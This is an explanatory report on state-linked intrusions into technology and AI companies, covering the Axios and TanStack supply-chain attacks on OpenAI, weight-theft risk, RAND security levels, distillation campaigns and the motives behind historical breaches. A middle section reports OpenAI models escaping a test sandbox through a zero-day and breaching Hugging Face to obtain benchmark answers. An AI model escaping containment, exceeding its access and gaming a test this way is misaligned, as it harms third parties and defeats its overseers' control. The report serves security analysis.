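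During those hours, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the process signed the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and the programming tool Codex. It had access to the signing certificate and to the material OpenAI used for notarization, Apple's process for checking and approving a developer's program. A thief who obtained both might have been able to distribute spyware that a Mac would accept as a genuine OpenAI program.

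OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate. It cited when the malware ran, when the certificate entered the signing job, and the order of the job's steps. Presumably the malware ran before the certificate was available. But OpenAI did not publish the sequence, and it also relied on unspecified "other mitigating factors", so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway. This was sensible because replacing a safe certificate would only force Mac users to update their applications, whereas keeping a stolen one could let hackers pass off malware as OpenAI's.

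OpenAI also hired an outside forensics firm and reviewed every notarization made with the old certificate, finding no unexpected ones. This is good evidence that nobody had used the certificate to get malware past Apple, but weaker evidence that nobody had stolen a copy, since a thief might have been waiting to use it.

OpenAI immediately blocked new notarizations with the old certificate and scheduled its cancellation for May 8, four weeks after the announcement. It delayed the cancellation because cancelling at once might have stopped Macs from installing or opening its genuine applications. Until then, a Mac would block a fake application signed with the old certificate unless the user overrode the warning.

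OpenAI blamed the incident on its own settings. Part of the signing process relied on a label that could be moved to newer code, when it should have specified one fixed version. OpenAI also set no minimum age for new packages. The malicious version of Axios was gone from npm in about three hours, so a one-day minimum would have kept it out.

### Why did Google and Microsoft blame North Korea?

Google attributed the attack to a group it calls UNC1069, and Microsoft to one it calls Sapphire Sleet. Microsoft says that the two overlap.

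Google's strongest evidence was the back door, a reworked version of WAVESHAPER, a program it had already linked to UNC1069. The new version could do more, but both versions contacted their servers in the same way and put files in the same folders. Both also used an uncommon label that made their web traffic look as if it came from Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP, even when it came from a Mac. Larsen and colleagues also found that somebody had connected to the attackers' server through a VPN machine that UNC1069 had used before.

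Microsoft linked Sapphire Sleet to both the server's domain name and the account that had created plain-crypto-js. Saayman noticed that the fake company and staged meeting resembled a method Google had already documented for UNC1069.

The code, servers and working methods together make a strong case that one group was responsible. Another plausible suspect was TeamPCP, an extortion-linked group that had poisoned several other software packages that month. Datadog Security Labs found that the methods did not match and judged with "reasonable confidence" that the campaigns were unrelated.

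There is less public evidence linking the group to the North Korean government. Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet a "North Korean state actor", while Google describes UNC1069 more cautiously as financially motivated and linked to North Korea. Neither company's report on Axios shows who gives the group its orders. A financial motive is consistent with state direction, because North Korea has long used hackers to raise funds. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News (2026) that North Korean hackers had historically used supply-chain attacks to steal cryptocurrency.

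### Was OpenAI a target?

OpenAI was almost certainly an incidental victim. The hackers tailored their deception to Saayman, and the poisoned package went to anyone who installed it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes OpenAI as one of many organizations affected and reports that the security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines. The group is also known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency. A certificate from a popular application could help with that by making malware look trustworthy, but there is no sign that the hackers knew they had come close to getting one.

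A company that was infected incidentally can still be targeted later, as some SolarWinds customers were. The Axios back door would have let the hackers choose victims in the same way, because it reported details of each infected computer and checked for new commands every minute. OpenAI has not said whether the copy on its system received any commands.

Even so, the incident meets the definition of a state-attributed intrusion more clearly than the SweetSpecter phishing does, because a program that two companies attribute to North Korean hackers ran on OpenAI's systems. The hackers may never have taken an interest in OpenAI itself.

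### TanStack: a bigger loss, with no named culprit

Six weeks after the Axios attack, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported that malware from another poisoned npm package, the common open-source library TanStack, had infected two employees' devices. The malware then got into some of the company's internal source code repositories and stole what OpenAI called "limited credential material".

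OpenAI said the attackers had taken no other information or code and it had seen no misuse of the stolen credentials. But the repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac and Windows applications, so the company had to replace its certificates again and asked Mac users to update by June 12.

This breach was more serious than the one through Axios, in which the attackers probably stole nothing from OpenAI. It was also partly avoidable, because the two infected devices did not yet have the protections that OpenAI began introducing after the Axios breach, such as a minimum age for new packages.

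OpenAI described the attack as part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud and did not say who was behind it. TeamPCP was also poisoning software packages in the same period, for quite different purposes from North Korea's, so the resemblance to the Axios attack is not a reason to suspect North Korea.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The agent then collected credentials and moved through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. It worked from many short-lived machines and left a log of more than 17,000 actions.

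Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible and did not accuse any state. It suspected that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial AI model's safeguards or used a freely available model that had none.

Someone judging by skill alone might well have attributed the attack to a state. It had many stages and moved very fast, and the best-known precedent was the Claude Code campaign, which Anthropic had blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group eight months earlier.

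On July 21 OpenAI announced that its own models had breached Hugging Face. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, from the news site Axios, reports that OpenAI had been testing the models on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped a closed test environment by exploiting a zero-day in Artifactory, a program for distributing software packages, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

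OpenAI and Hugging Face at first gave different accounts of the entry point. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a second zero-day, while Hugging Face mentioned the malicious dataset. Both accounts could be right if the zero-day was one of the weaknesses that the dataset exploited.

The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's employees reportedly did not see signs of the escape until the weekend after Hugging Face's announcement. The models had also broken into accounts on other online services.

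A guess based on the attack's sophistication would therefore have been wrong about almost everything. No spy agency or criminal gang was involved, and as far as anyone knows, no person decided to attack Hugging Face. Even the company's more cautious guess about the model was wrong, because the company had not considered that an AI developer might be running the attacker.

The argument that a skilled attack points to a state, which one expert made about Operation Aurora, gets weaker as more people gain access to capable AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI's models had done in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks.

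The agent's aim was a better clue than its skill to whether a state was behind it. It was trying to get the answers to one of OpenAI's tests, which would have been of little use to a foreign intelligence service. The agent's caution was harder to interpret. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This would be odd for a saboteur, but a careful spy might do it too.

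Hugging Face's investigators needed OpenAI's own records to attribute the attack because they had no earlier operations by OpenAI's models to compare it with. In the Axios case, Google and Microsoft named a suspect within about a day of the attack because the hackers had reused code and servers from earlier operations.

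## Has a state stolen the weights of a frontier AI model?

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The closest thing to an allegation comes from unnamed lab insiders, who claimed in Harris and Harris's report that states were regularly stealing such weights. The report does not specify a model, a state or a date.

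This is only modest evidence that no theft has happened. A spy agency could copy a model without the developer noticing, and a developer that did notice might not have to tell the public. Security reviews that became public in December 2026 suggest that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep out a capable state. US agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another and requires neither a break-in nor the weights.

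### What would a thief need?

The research institute RAND (2024) called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could skip that expense, but would still need computers to run the model and a description of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

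Weights take longer to copy than most secrets because they are so large. RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes and expected them to grow. An intruder sending out one gigabit per second would need about four and a half hours to copy two terabytes of weights. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. But the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed in their victims' networks for more than a year on average, so such a limit helps only if somebody is also looking for slow transfers.

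RAND counted one frontier model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024, and attributed neither leak to a state. The public learned about these leaks because copies appeared online, but a spy agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

### How much does the silence prove?

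Microsoft learned that hackers had its signing key only because they used it against a customer that was watching its logs. The tokens they forged with it worked only when sent to Microsoft's servers. A thief who has copied a model never needs to contact the developer again, so the copying may be the developer's only chance to detect the theft.

AI developers do not always notice unusual activity on their systems. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks. The key let the contractors use the models but not copy them, so nobody took any weights. According to a letter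 from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic also took about three months to discover that one of its models had reached outside systems during a test.

A developer that discovered a theft might also be able to keep it secret. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to tell investors about intrusions they consider material. That now includes Anthropic, which according to Constantin listed its shares in mid-November 2026. The theft of its best model would presumably qualify. But the US Department of Justice can delay such a notice, as it did with F5, and the theft of an AI model would be an obvious candidate for a delay. Private companies have more freedom. OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI about the 2023 breach of its forum.

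Some newer rules apply specifically to AI developers, but they mostly call for reports to officials. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on two of them, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB-53, for a sample safety policy. Developers that sign the EU code agree to report serious incidents, including thefts of weights, to the EU's AI Office. The California law, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report stolen weights to the state's emergency services office, but only if the theft results in death or injury. Under that law, a developer would probably not have to report a theft by a spy agency that quietly studied the model.

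In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for revealing a lot of information in August 2026 "that it did not have to disclose", some of it alarming. But his praise presumed that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic's openness about smaller failures makes it somewhat less likely that the company is hiding a known theft, but it has no bearing on whether a theft went undetected.

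### RAND's five security levels

RAND also set out five levels of security for weights. It defined each by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers |
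| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies. It listed ways to steal weights, from hacking to physical access, and asked the experts which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. The scores are rough averages of their opinions, which sometimes differed significantly, so the difference between a rating of level 3 and one just below it does not mean much. The gap between levels 3 and 4 is more important, because defenses at level 3 are not designed to stop a determined state.

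RAND's security levels apply only to weights. RAND noted that a model's architecture is much easier to steal because it contains far less information, so an engineer could memorize it. A developer could reach level 5 and still lose a training secret that one researcher can explain to another in ten minutes.

### The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the report.

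Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully" at level 3. Anne Neuberger, the former official who announced the White House's SolarWinds figures, said the labs should be required to do much more. RAND thanked Neuberger for contributing to its 2024 study, so her view is not entirely independent of the scale.

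Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but an outsider may miss a company's weaknesses as well as its best defenses, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too low.

A break-in at OpenAI that September also suggests that its defenses had gaps. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had used Claude to help them break into the company. The break-in does not show that they could have reached the weights, which a developer should protect much better than its other systems.

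Stronger security could slow the development of new models. Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten controls on their suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Isolation is especially difficult because the computers that hold the weights have to receive customers' requests online. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the labs.

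### What does Anthropic concede?

Anthropic had already acknowledged much of the problem in its risk report that August. Its security standard is called ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3"), which is different from RAND's level 3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document, explains that ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state hackers who combine new zero-days are "out of scope". Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers.

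Anthropic therefore disputes how RAND reached its rating but agrees that a capable state could probably get past the company's defenses. This conclusion about Anthropic does not depend on the newspaper's unnamed sources. The evidence against OpenAI is weaker, because Anthropic cannot know everything about a competitor's security.

The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes Anthropic's original reason for leaving states out of its security standard. Anthropic expected tests to confirm that the model would not "meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This was easier to believe of earlier models. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model was a significant advance in hacking ability, and even a state with skilled hackers could use a model that finds and exploits flaws quickly. The essay argues that Anthropic is probably failing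 to meet even this narrower standard. It interprets the exception for states as not covering staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, who might not need a zero-day to reach the weights.

The risk report lists ten protections for weights, including limits on outgoing traffic, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and a ban on running unapproved programs. Staff with powerful cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour, so a thief who stole one of their authentication tokens could use it for an hour at most. These are sensible measures against many of the methods in the earlier cases. But Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell how fully those six protections apply.

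Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. Its models now run in more data centers, belonging to providers whose security varies. AI is also improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defenses.

### Turnstiles, vetting and a bug

In November 2026 the Financial Times described how AI developers were trying to keep spies out of their offices. According to Constantin, OpenAI had hired from the CIA and used turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff for risks, and had an advisory council that included David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit the building where its most advanced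 AI team worked.

Anthropic also told prospective investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It warned that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. A spy on the staff could be more dangerous than an outside hacker because the company would have given the spy access to its systems.

Constantin also mentions a hidden listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Such a device could pick up a training secret or a password read aloud, but it could not copy terabytes of weights, and finding it would not show who had planted it.

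These precautions mainly address insiders and visitors. They would do little against an intruder who broke in over the internet, as the hackers did in most of the earlier cases. Network protections such as those described in Anthropic's risk report are more relevant there.

### Distillation: learning from a model's answers

To distill a model, a company sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar answers. For example, it might ask the "teacher" model to solve 100,000 programming problems and explain each step. The "student" model then learns to imitate both the solutions and the explanations. Developers often do this with their own models to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

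In practice, nobody can reconstruct a frontier model's weights from its text answers. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers has its own weights and may differ in size and architecture. It mainly learns the skills its makers asked the teacher about, and it may learn them imperfectly. A thief with the teacher's weights would have the whole model, could try to remove its safeguards, and could train it further.

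Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's risk report describes a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company planned to use only internally. A competitor could not distill such a model, but a hacker who got into the right part of Anthropic's network could steal its weights.

Distillation can still be very useful. Anthropic tested this by training basic models on saved conversations with Claude, then repeating the training with conversations in which a program had shortened or paraphrased Claude's reasoning. The altered conversations improved the models' programming and hacking much less, though the results for biology were mixed. This suggests that a model's reasoning is especially valuable to a copier, which is why developers often hide it or show only a summary. Anthropic described these defenses as "not yet highly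 robust".

Anthropic expects stealing model weights to become more attractive relative to distillation as it checks customers more strictly and protects its outputs better.

### The American advisory

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

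American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software could automatically switch to another. The agencies recommend that developers look for such patterns, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so the copied material is less useful.

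According to the advisory, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

The advisory accuses companies of using American models in ways that broke the developers' terms of use. It does not allege a state intrusion or describe any break-in to the developers' networks. On the Chinese government's role, it says only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and a government can be aware of something without ordering, funding or benefiting from it. The agencies may be basing this assessment on intelligence they have not published.

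### The companies' own accusations

Anthropic made similar accusations that month in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). It had detected seven distillation campaigns by Chinese labs since February, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). In the largest one described, operators affiliated with Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to try to get transcripts of its reasoning.

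DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot allegedly fed users' conversations with their own models into Claude, without the users' knowledge, and trained on Claude's responses. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information from large companies and "state-affiliated actors". If those actors included Chinese officials, it would be slightly surprising for Beijing to have directed campaigns that sent its own officials' data to an American company.

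The intermediaries often used fake accounts, stolen credit cards and keys stolen from legitimate customers. So distillation can involve crimes, including break-ins at other companies, even when nobody has hacked the AI developer.

OpenAI described a smaller campaign on September 30. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and that the number of users had reached 15,000 by the time it stopped the campaign on July 28. The users had found a way to make the model reveal reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. OpenAI said they had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or directly accessed stored conversations, and that it had since fixed the flaw.

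OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but gave no technical evidence, citing security. It did not know whether all the activity was related.

### How good is the evidence for distillation?

The accusations are probably broadly correct, because three agencies and two companies describe similar methods, and the companies can see the requests on their own systems. The details are less reliable.

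The advisory's section on DeepSeek contains dates that cannot be right. It states that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek copied from a list of models that includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The copied material was supposedly for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but the original versions of both came out before any of the Claude models on the list. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to them. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download from OpenAI without a fake account. These mistakes suggest that the agencies did not check their lists carefully, but they do not refute the main accusation.

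It is also hard to tell who sent a request through an intermediary. A programmer in China who wants to use Claude may go through the same transfer station as a lab that is distilling it. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary software development. Because some intermediaries save customers' conversations and sell them, a lab can also train on exchanges it did not send. Anthropic's count of 151 million is more specific than the agencies' "millions", but outsiders cannot check how much of that traffic ended up as training data.

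DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it told reviewers of its *Nature* paper on R1 that it had not trained the model on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its training data came partly from the web, which already contained text generated by other companies' AI. A model may therefore resemble another company's model without deliberate distillation. This could explain some similarities, but not the use of thousands of coordinated accounts to request hidden reasoning.

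If the accusations are true, the campaigns also suggest that as of mid-2026 the accused companies did not have the weights of the models they were distilling. A company with Claude's weights could generate as many answers as it liked on its own computers, without fake accounts or intermediaries and without Anthropic knowing. Alibaba's operators would have had little reason to send Claude 151 million requests in three months if the company already had the model. The campaigns are much weaker evidence about whether China's intelligence services have the weights, because those services might steal a model for their own use and not share it with Alibaba.

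## What did the intruders seek, and what did they obtain?

In most known cases, the intruders wanted a way into other people's accounts, networks or messages. Thefts of a company's own technology appear less often in the public record, but companies have less reason to disclose them.

In the table, "confirmed" means that the victim, its investigators or an official inquiry has acknowledged the loss. "Only reported" means that the loss appears only in prosecutors' allegations, leaked documents or accounts from unnamed sources, or that the victim thinks it likely.

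| Case | Accused state | Sought | Confirmed taken | Only reported taken | Basis of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | China | Activists' email, login code | Unspecified intellectual property, details of two mailboxes | Login code, surveillance orders | Company assessments, a leaked cable |
| RSA, 2011 | China | Secrets behind login codes | SecurID seeds | Nothing further | An official's testimony, company assessments |
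| Yahoo, 2014 | Russia | Selected people's email, money | Data on 500 million accounts | Cookie code, contents of 6,500 accounts | Indictment |
| Cloud Hopper, from 2014 | China | Clients' files | Nothing specific | Administrators' passwords, clients' files | Indictment |
| Chengdu 404, 2015–2017 | China, loosely | Code, certificates, profit | Nothing specific | Code, certificates, customers' logins | Indictment |
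| CCleaner, 2017 | China, tentatively | Access to large technology firms | Nothing from those firms | Nothing | Security firms' analysis |
| MUSCULAR, revealed 2013 | US and UK | Google and Yahoo users' messages | Nothing | 181 million records in 30 days | Leaked documents |
| Huawei, revealed 2014 | US | Military links, ways into its products | Nothing | Staff email, product code, customer list | Leaked documents |
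| Gemalto, 2010 | US and UK | SIM card keys | Nothing | Keys, probably few from Gemalto itself | Leaked documents |
| SolarWinds and its customers, 2019–2021 | Russia | Keys, selected people's email, code | Microsoft and Mimecast code, a Mimecast certificate, FireEye's tools | SolarWinds' own code | US and UK government statements |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | China | Email of officials working on China | The key, about 60,000 State Department emails | Nothing further | Government review board, Microsoft |
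| Microsoft email, 2023–2024 | Russia | Microsoft's knowledge of the hackers | Staff email, with customers' secrets in it | Nothing further | Microsoft, US government |
| HPE, 2023 | Russia | Not known | Staff email, some files | Nothing further | HPE |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Unnamed | Access to its global network | Contents of internal pages and bug tickets | 76 code repositories | Cloudflare |
| F5, disclosed 2025 | China | Not known | Product code, records of flaws, notes on customers | Nothing further | F5, US government, unnamed sources |
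| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | China | Email, and probably flaws and routes to customers | Code, email, passwords | Nothing further | Google |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | China | Customers' Microsoft accounts | A backup credential | Nothing further | Microsoft |
| OpenAI, via Axios, 2026 | North Korea | Probably other people's cryptocurrency | Nothing | Nothing | Google, Microsoft |

The 2023 breach of OpenAI is left out because nobody has attributed it to a state, and the Claude Code campaign because Anthropic described only in general terms what the hackers took.

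RSA was vague about what it had lost, but the Cyber Safety Review Board states as fact that the attackers stole the secret keys used to generate its login codes. Unnamed sources blame China for the F5 intrusion, but the US government has publicly supported only part of that accusation. CISA's emergency directive, quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), blames a "nation-state affiliated" hacker but names no country.

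### Five kinds of haul

The stolen material falls into five kinds. One intrusion can yield several of them, so the counts add up to more than 18.

| Kind of haul | Cases | Which cases | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of further access, such as keys, certificates, passwords and login code | 11 | Google, RSA, Yahoo, Cloud Hopper, Chengdu 404, SolarWinds, both Microsoft cases, Cloudflare, BRICKSTORM, ConnectWise | Gemalto, F5 |
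| Other people's communications | 9 | Google, Yahoo, MUSCULAR, Huawei, SolarWinds, both Microsoft cases, HPE, BRICKSTORM | None |
| Routes to customers | 8 | RSA, Cloud Hopper, Chengdu 404, CCleaner, SolarWinds, both Microsoft cases, ConnectWise | F5, BRICKSTORM |
| Product technology | 5 | Chengdu 404, Huawei, SolarWinds, F5, BRICKSTORM | Google, Microsoft email, Cloudflare |
| Knowledge of investigations into the intruders | 3 | Google, Microsoft email, Cloudflare | HPE |

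A case counts as a route to customers only if the intruders entered, or tried to enter, a customer organization's network or cloud account. Yahoo's users were individuals, so their mailboxes count only as communications.

Source code is the hardest material to classify because it can be both part of a product and a means of access. Google's login code was part of its products, but a spy would want it mainly for getting into accounts, so this report classifies it as a means of access. The code that the SolarWinds intruders downloaded from Microsoft belongs in both categories because it included login components and ordinary product features. F5's records of unfixed flaws describe its product, but they could also be used to break into its customers' networks.

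Weak and strong evidence also count equally in these numbers. The Google intrusion is counted under communications, although the intruders saw only the subject lines and account details of two mailboxes.

The evidence is weakest on whether intruders learned about investigations. The claim about surveillance orders at Google comes from unnamed officials. Microsoft reported that the Russian hackers had looked for information about themselves, but did not say what they found. Only Cloudflare has confirmed that its intruders opened such material. They opened tickets about its response to the Okta breach, which had supplied their credentials. HPE's intruders read the email of security staff, which may have served the same purpose.

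### Are technology firms mainly a way to reach others?

Thirteen of the 18 cases fit the idea that states attack technology firms mainly to reach someone else. In 11 of them, the intruders read other people's messages or entered other organizations' systems, or at least tried to. In the other two, Huawei and Gemalto, leaked documents describe such an aim. The five cases that don't fit are HPE, Cloudflare, F5, BRICKSTORM and OpenAI.

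The thefts of product code at F5 and the BRICKSTORM victims don't necessarily contradict this idea. CISA warned in its directive that F5's code would help the thieves find new flaws through "static and dynamic analysis", which means reading a program's code and watching the program run. They could then use the flaws against F5's customers. The idea is hard to refute because almost anything a software company owns could help someone attack the people who use its products.

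State hackers may have sought a technology for its own sake in the Microsoft key case. Before Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, Storm-0558 had taken over an Affirmed engineer's computer. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it believed the group had picked this engineer for their experience with 5G and advanced networking. If so, the hackers were after telecoms technology and got a way into Microsoft only because Microsoft later bought Affirmed. They may not have been planning to reach government email when they began.

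Older cases show that hackers have stolen designs over networks too. The Washington think tank CSIS lists Chinese espionage cases in the United States since 2000. In one from 2003, hackers copied nuclear weapons test data and stealth aircraft data from a naval weapons station. In another, from 2004, an employee of an American software firm broke into the company's computer system and tried to take its technology to China. The firm made software for oil companies, so the employee presumably wanted the technology itself. A count of network intrusions by outsiders leaves out cases like this one, so it may understate how important technology is to spies.

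Uneven disclosure distorts the count further, because a company can often keep quiet about a stolen design but has to tell customers when they need to change their passwords. OpenAI's executives did not publicize the 2023 breach because, according to The Star, the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Google called its 2010 disclosure an "unusual step", and most of the other Aurora targets never spoke publicly. Even in the Microsoft key case, legal and contractual limits kept Microsoft from giving the government some information about victims without their consent.

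Intrusions that reach customers are also easier to discover. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes before Microsoft knew of the intrusion. No customer would have noticed if the hackers had only copied Microsoft's designs.

The idea therefore describes the publicly known intrusions well, but it is a less reliable guide to what states want from technology firms in general. It may fit AI developers especially badly, because model weights and training methods are valuable even to a thief with no interest in the developer's customers.

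### How investigators infer a motive

Investigators seldom see the intruders' orders, so they usually infer their goals from what they searched for, which files they opened and whose accounts they chose.

Cloudflare had unusually good logs of what its intruders looked for. The intruders searched the internal wiki for secrets and tokens, and for openconnect and cloudflared, two programs used for remote connections. They opened pages about password resets and server configuration but did not seek customers' data. Prince and colleagues concluded that the goal was "persistent and widespread access" to the company's global network.

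The searches fit that conclusion, but almost any intruder in an unfamiliar network begins by looking for ways to stay and to gain more access. The searches are much better evidence of what the hackers planned to do next than of why they came. Cloudflare's logs also recorded failed attempts to enter the systems that build and release its software. These attempts are more revealing, because an intruder who controlled those systems might have tampered with Cloudflare's software, as the SVR did with SolarWinds'. Because the attempts failed, nobody can tell whether the hackers planned to do that.

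The choice of victims is often better evidence of what intruders sought than their search terms. In June 2023 the State Department's security staff quickly realized that the first compromised mailboxes belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, which helped them narrow the investigation. The Cyber Safety Review Board still called the trip only a "potential partial rationale". The victims also included three think tanks. The Board never learned why the hackers had chosen particular people in Britain.

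The Huawei case is a rare chance to check this kind of reasoning, because the intruders' stated aims leaked. If Huawei's security staff had caught the NSA copying product code and a customer list, they could reasonably have concluded that an American competitor had ordered the theft. The leaked documents describe quite different aims, for which the same files would have been just as useful.

Early conclusions can also be too narrow, as Google's probably was when it named access to activists' email as a primary goal of the Aurora attackers. Schwartz reported an official's warning that the attack might have been meant to deceive American intelligence agencies. No public evidence supports this, but an intruder who expects to be discovered could open files just to mislead investigators.

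Some took David Aucsmith's remark about wiretap orders as confirmation of the story about Google. But Aucsmith told SC Magazine, in an article that iTnews republished, that he had not meant to cite any Microsoft "findings about motive".

Large thefts of data are especially hard to interpret because they are consistent with many motives. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian hackers compromised email accounts at 27 federal prosecutors' offices, including more than 80% of staff accounts at some offices. The security newsletter Risky Business asked what Russia wanted with those mailboxes. Prosecutors' email could contain evidence against Russian hackers, the names of informants or details of sanctions cases, and the number of accounts does not show which of these Russia wanted.

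Intruders in the same operation may have different motives. During the FSB's operation against Yahoo, Alexsey Belan searched accounts for gift cards, and someone who saw only those searches would have mistaken the whole operation for petty crime.

### Documented use of stolen material

In eight cases, victims, investigators or prosecutors have described how the intruders used what they stole or tried to use it:

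- RSA: stolen SecurID information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin
- Yahoo: stolen account data to forge cookies
- Cloud Hopper: administrators' passwords to enter clients' systems
- Chengdu 404: customers' logins to enter their networks
- SolarWinds: Mimecast's certificate against a handful of its customers
- Microsoft signing key: forged tokens to read government email
- Microsoft email: stolen secrets to enter source code repositories and a Veterans Affairs account
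- ConnectWise: one credential to log in to many customers' accounts

The evidence is most direct for the Microsoft signing key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft obtained the malware that the hackers used to sign their tokens. After disabling the key, Microsoft also watched them try and fail to make new tokens.

All eight cases involve material that helps an intruder log in. Spies probably use other stolen material too, but a login leaves a record on the computer that receives it, while nobody outside the spy agency can see its analysts reading a stolen email or searching code for flaws. In March 2024 Microsoft (2024) suggested that Midnight Blizzard might also be using the stolen information to "accumulate a picture of areas to attack", which would be very hard to prove.

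### Suspected use: the F5 flaw

The strongest suspicion concerns a flaw in F5's BIG-IP Access Policy Manager, which controls who can log in to an organization's applications. F5 released a fix on October 15, 2025, the day it disclosed the theft of its code and records of flaws. At the time, F5 believed an attacker could use the flaw only to disrupt the system.

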